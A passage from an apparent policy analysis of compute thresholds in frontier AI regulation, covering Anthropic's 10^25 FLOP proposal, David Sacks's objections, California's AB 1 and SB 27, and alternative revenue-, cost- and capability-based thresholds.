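Leaving the decision to the legislature makes elected politicians responsible for it, but the process is slow. If the Department recommended a change in January 2027 and legislators passed it that autumn, the change would probably take effect in January 2028. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it would have fallen by almost two-thirds by then.

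A legislature could save time by letting an agency move the threshold within fixed limits, say between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. Companies would know the range in advance, and the agency couldn't bring a small university project under the law. A change should apply only to models whose main training run starts after it, because a developer can't take back compute it has already used.

### Anthropic, Sacks and 10^25

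In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower American threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually. Anthropic says that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that it may then make sense to add a threshold based on capabilities.

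The financial conditions exclude most companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026) lists only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as covered by the proposal. Anthropic's earlier *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested wider coverage, with possible cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in research or capital spending.

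In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objected to its compute threshold, which EconoTimes put at about a hundredth of the compute of leading models. Sacks wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as drafted "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). At the end of November, Sacks added that the rules would cost smaller developers relatively more and give the large laboratories an advantage.

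A compute threshold alone would indeed cover start-ups, because 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's price. But a start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, earns $50 million a year and spends $100 million on research would meet neither of the June proposal's financial conditions, so the proposal wouldn't apply to it. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft bill represents the June proposals, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). If the draft keeps the financial conditions, Sacks's objection doesn't apply to most start-ups today.

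Sacks's objection is harder to dismiss because he said "eventually". Anthropic would adjust the $500 million threshold for inflation, but AI revenue is growing much faster than prices. A software company that earned $600 million from AI products and spent $14 million training one model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would come under rules written for the leading laboratories. Compliance costs of $5 million a year would be almost 1 percent of its revenue, compared with 0.05 percent for a company earning $10 billion. An agency that reviewed the financial thresholds annually could raise them before many such companies crossed them, but only if it had the power to change them.

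The comparison with 10^27 is less convincing. It may be right for the largest models, but Anthropic's disclosure shows that some frontier models take less than 10^26, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold. Keeping the threshold at 10^26 to protect start-ups would also exempt those models.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime. A court can consider whether a product was defective and caused harm without knowing how much compute went into it. This avoids nearly every problem of counting compute, but courts act only after someone has been harmed, and a small company may be unable to pay for a disaster. Liability and thresholds can also coexist. The EU has both the AI Act and new strict product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026.

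Safety advocates, by contrast, criticised the draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because evaluators wouldn't need a licence and the government would have to go to court to block a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic has promised to rewrite the section on overriding state laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 7 December that the team had gone beyond its task in drafting the text, which he hadn't read (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*).

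### California's new bills

In November 2026 California published a report on its next steps, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Governor's summary recommends independent testing throughout a model's development, power to order an emergency shutdown, and power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. None of its recommendations changes the compute threshold, but it also calls for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, that would give every AI company some duties, and the threshold would decide only which companies had more.

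On 7 December, less than four weeks before the Department of Technology's first review was due, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) announced AB 1, a bill that would revise SB 53. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that supports the bill, AB 1 would lower the compute threshold to 10^25, strengthen enforcement and place outside evaluators inside AI companies.

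Sacks's concern applies more directly to lowering the threshold inside SB 53 than to Anthropic's proposal, because SB 53's basic reporting duties apply regardless of a developer's revenue. If AB 1 changed only the threshold, a company that spent $14 million training a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would take on those duties. The duties are fairly light, and Mowshowitz argues that the bill's meaningful restrictions affect only frontier laboratories. The lower threshold would also match Europe's, although New York and Illinois would still use 10^26 FLOP unless they lowered theirs too.

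Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced the same day, uses 10^25 FLOP for a different purpose, to slow AI development. It would limit the share of compute that "very large" developers can use for frontier research, and make them wait before using a new frontier model to speed up their own research. Developers count as very large if they have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months. The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

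In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill but consider its compute threshold a serious weakness. They advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the bill's faults. They worry that companies could do their research with models just below 10^25, which the waiting period doesn't cover. They think algorithms already improve fast enough for a new model of that size to beat larger, older models that have completed the wait of several months.

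The worry assumes faster progress than the published measurements show. At an eight-month halving time, six months of progress would let a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP match an older one trained with about 1.7 × 10^25. To match an older model trained with 10^26, developers would need to halve the required compute every 1.8 months, which is several times faster than the measured rate. Progress that fast isn't impossible, since the measurements end in 2023, AI systems now do more of the research, and a small model can be trained on a stronger model's outputs.

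Lifland and colleagues also point out that the $1 billion test counts only research on models above 10^25. A company with a $1.6 billion research budget could stop being a very large developer by moving $700 million of it to smaller models. Companies have much more reason to do this under SB 27 than under SB 53, because staying below the threshold avoids a limit on their research, not just a report. A threshold that works well enough for disclosure may therefore fail when crossing it has much greater consequences.

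### Other ways to draw the line

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared at the Governor's request, distinguishes thresholds based on the developer, the cost of training, the model and the model's effects on society. Each type would remove some of the doubts that a fixed compute threshold raises, but would create others.

Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. The threshold would then rise as the largest runs grow, without a new decision each time. Kumar and Manning projected that a threshold of this type would cover a fairly stable 14 to 16 new models a year.

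The main difficulty with tying the threshold to the largest training run is that companies keep their largest compute totals secret. The threshold would also depend on one company's choices. If the largest run took 10^27 FLOP, a threshold set at a tenth of that would be 10^26. If another company then trained a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 would no longer be covered, although nothing about it had changed. Erben and colleagues suggest following the overall trend among frontier models instead, which would make the threshold less sensitive to a single run. A regulator could also publish the figure once a year so that developers could plan.

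A relative line would also still miss the most efficient developers, as any ranking by compute does.

Casper and colleagues propose a separate threshold based on the cost of training. Even if the sum stays fixed, this threshold would loosen over time, which may not be what a regulator wants. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, $100 million buys about 39 percent more each year. If better algorithms also halve the compute needed for the same performance every eight months, a developer could get the equivalent of nearly four times as much compute for the same money after one year. The most capable model below the cost threshold would therefore improve quickly.

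Cost also depends on whose prices the developer uses. On H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation, 6 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 42 million chip-hours. That costs $84 million at $2 an hour and $126 million at $3, so whether a $100 million threshold covers the model depends on the rental price. SB 1047 specified the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, which settles which price to use but may be far from what a company with its own data centres pays.

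A test based on a company's revenue or research spending avoids most of the questions about individual models. The regulator doesn't have to decide whether a merged model is new, which of three models an experiment helped, or how much of a teacher model's compute counts toward its student. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating at the company level in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), partly because some risks come from what a company does as a whole, such as how well it protects its secrets. Singer and colleagues treat which companies to cover as one of the main decisions California still has to make in carrying out SB 53.

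Companies already audit their revenue, so outsiders can check it fairly easily. Research spending is harder to check because an engineer may spend the morning on a new model and the afternoon on a customer's problem, and dividing that salary is another joint-cost problem. But a laboratory can train a powerful model before it has sold anything, which is a good reason to let either high revenue or high spending meet the threshold, as Anthropic proposes. Even that test would miss a small, efficient company with a dangerous model, the case that SB 53's findings leave to future legislation.

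The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, to develop a definition based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and update it regularly. This would directly address the errors that come from using compute as a proxy. The definition would cover a distilled model that could help an attacker, however little compute it took, and exclude a large but weak model.

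But a test score has a margin of error too. Suppose the law covered any model that completed at least half of 200 hacking tasks. A model with a true success rate of 50 percent would score below 46.5 percent or above 53.5 percent about a third of the time by chance. The rules would also have to specify how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use and whether its safeguards are on, since each of these can change the score more than chance does.

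A capability test works best as a second stage after a compute threshold, as Heim and Koessler recommend, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act already lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators as well as change the compute threshold, so the Commission could move towards this two-stage approach without a new law.

### Evidence for a review

Erben and colleagues don't include the number of strong models below the threshold among the factors they want regulators to review. A regulator could find out by asking the developers of the 20 models that do best on independent tests for each model's compute total. It could also check how many models above the threshold are clearly weak.

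Suppose a threshold of 10^26 covers 30 models, including 13 of the 20 strongest, and a threshold of 10^25 would cover 110 models, including all 20. Lowering the threshold would bring in seven more strong models and 73 weaker ones. If the only duty were a report that cost $70,000 to prepare, covering these 80 models would cost developers $5.6 million. If each model needed a $2 million outside evaluation instead, it would cost them $160 million.

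The right threshold therefore depends on how expensive the duty is. A legislature could require reports on models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and require outside evaluations only for models that do well on capability tests or belong to very large developers. Changing the reporting threshold would then be a fairly small decision, which an agency could make every year without much risk to start-ups.

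California doesn't yet collect the figures for such a comparison. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report the compute of models below 10^26, so the Department of Technology's first review must rely on outside estimates and voluntary disclosures like McCandlish's. To learn which strong models fall below the threshold, the state would need developers to report the compute of those models too.
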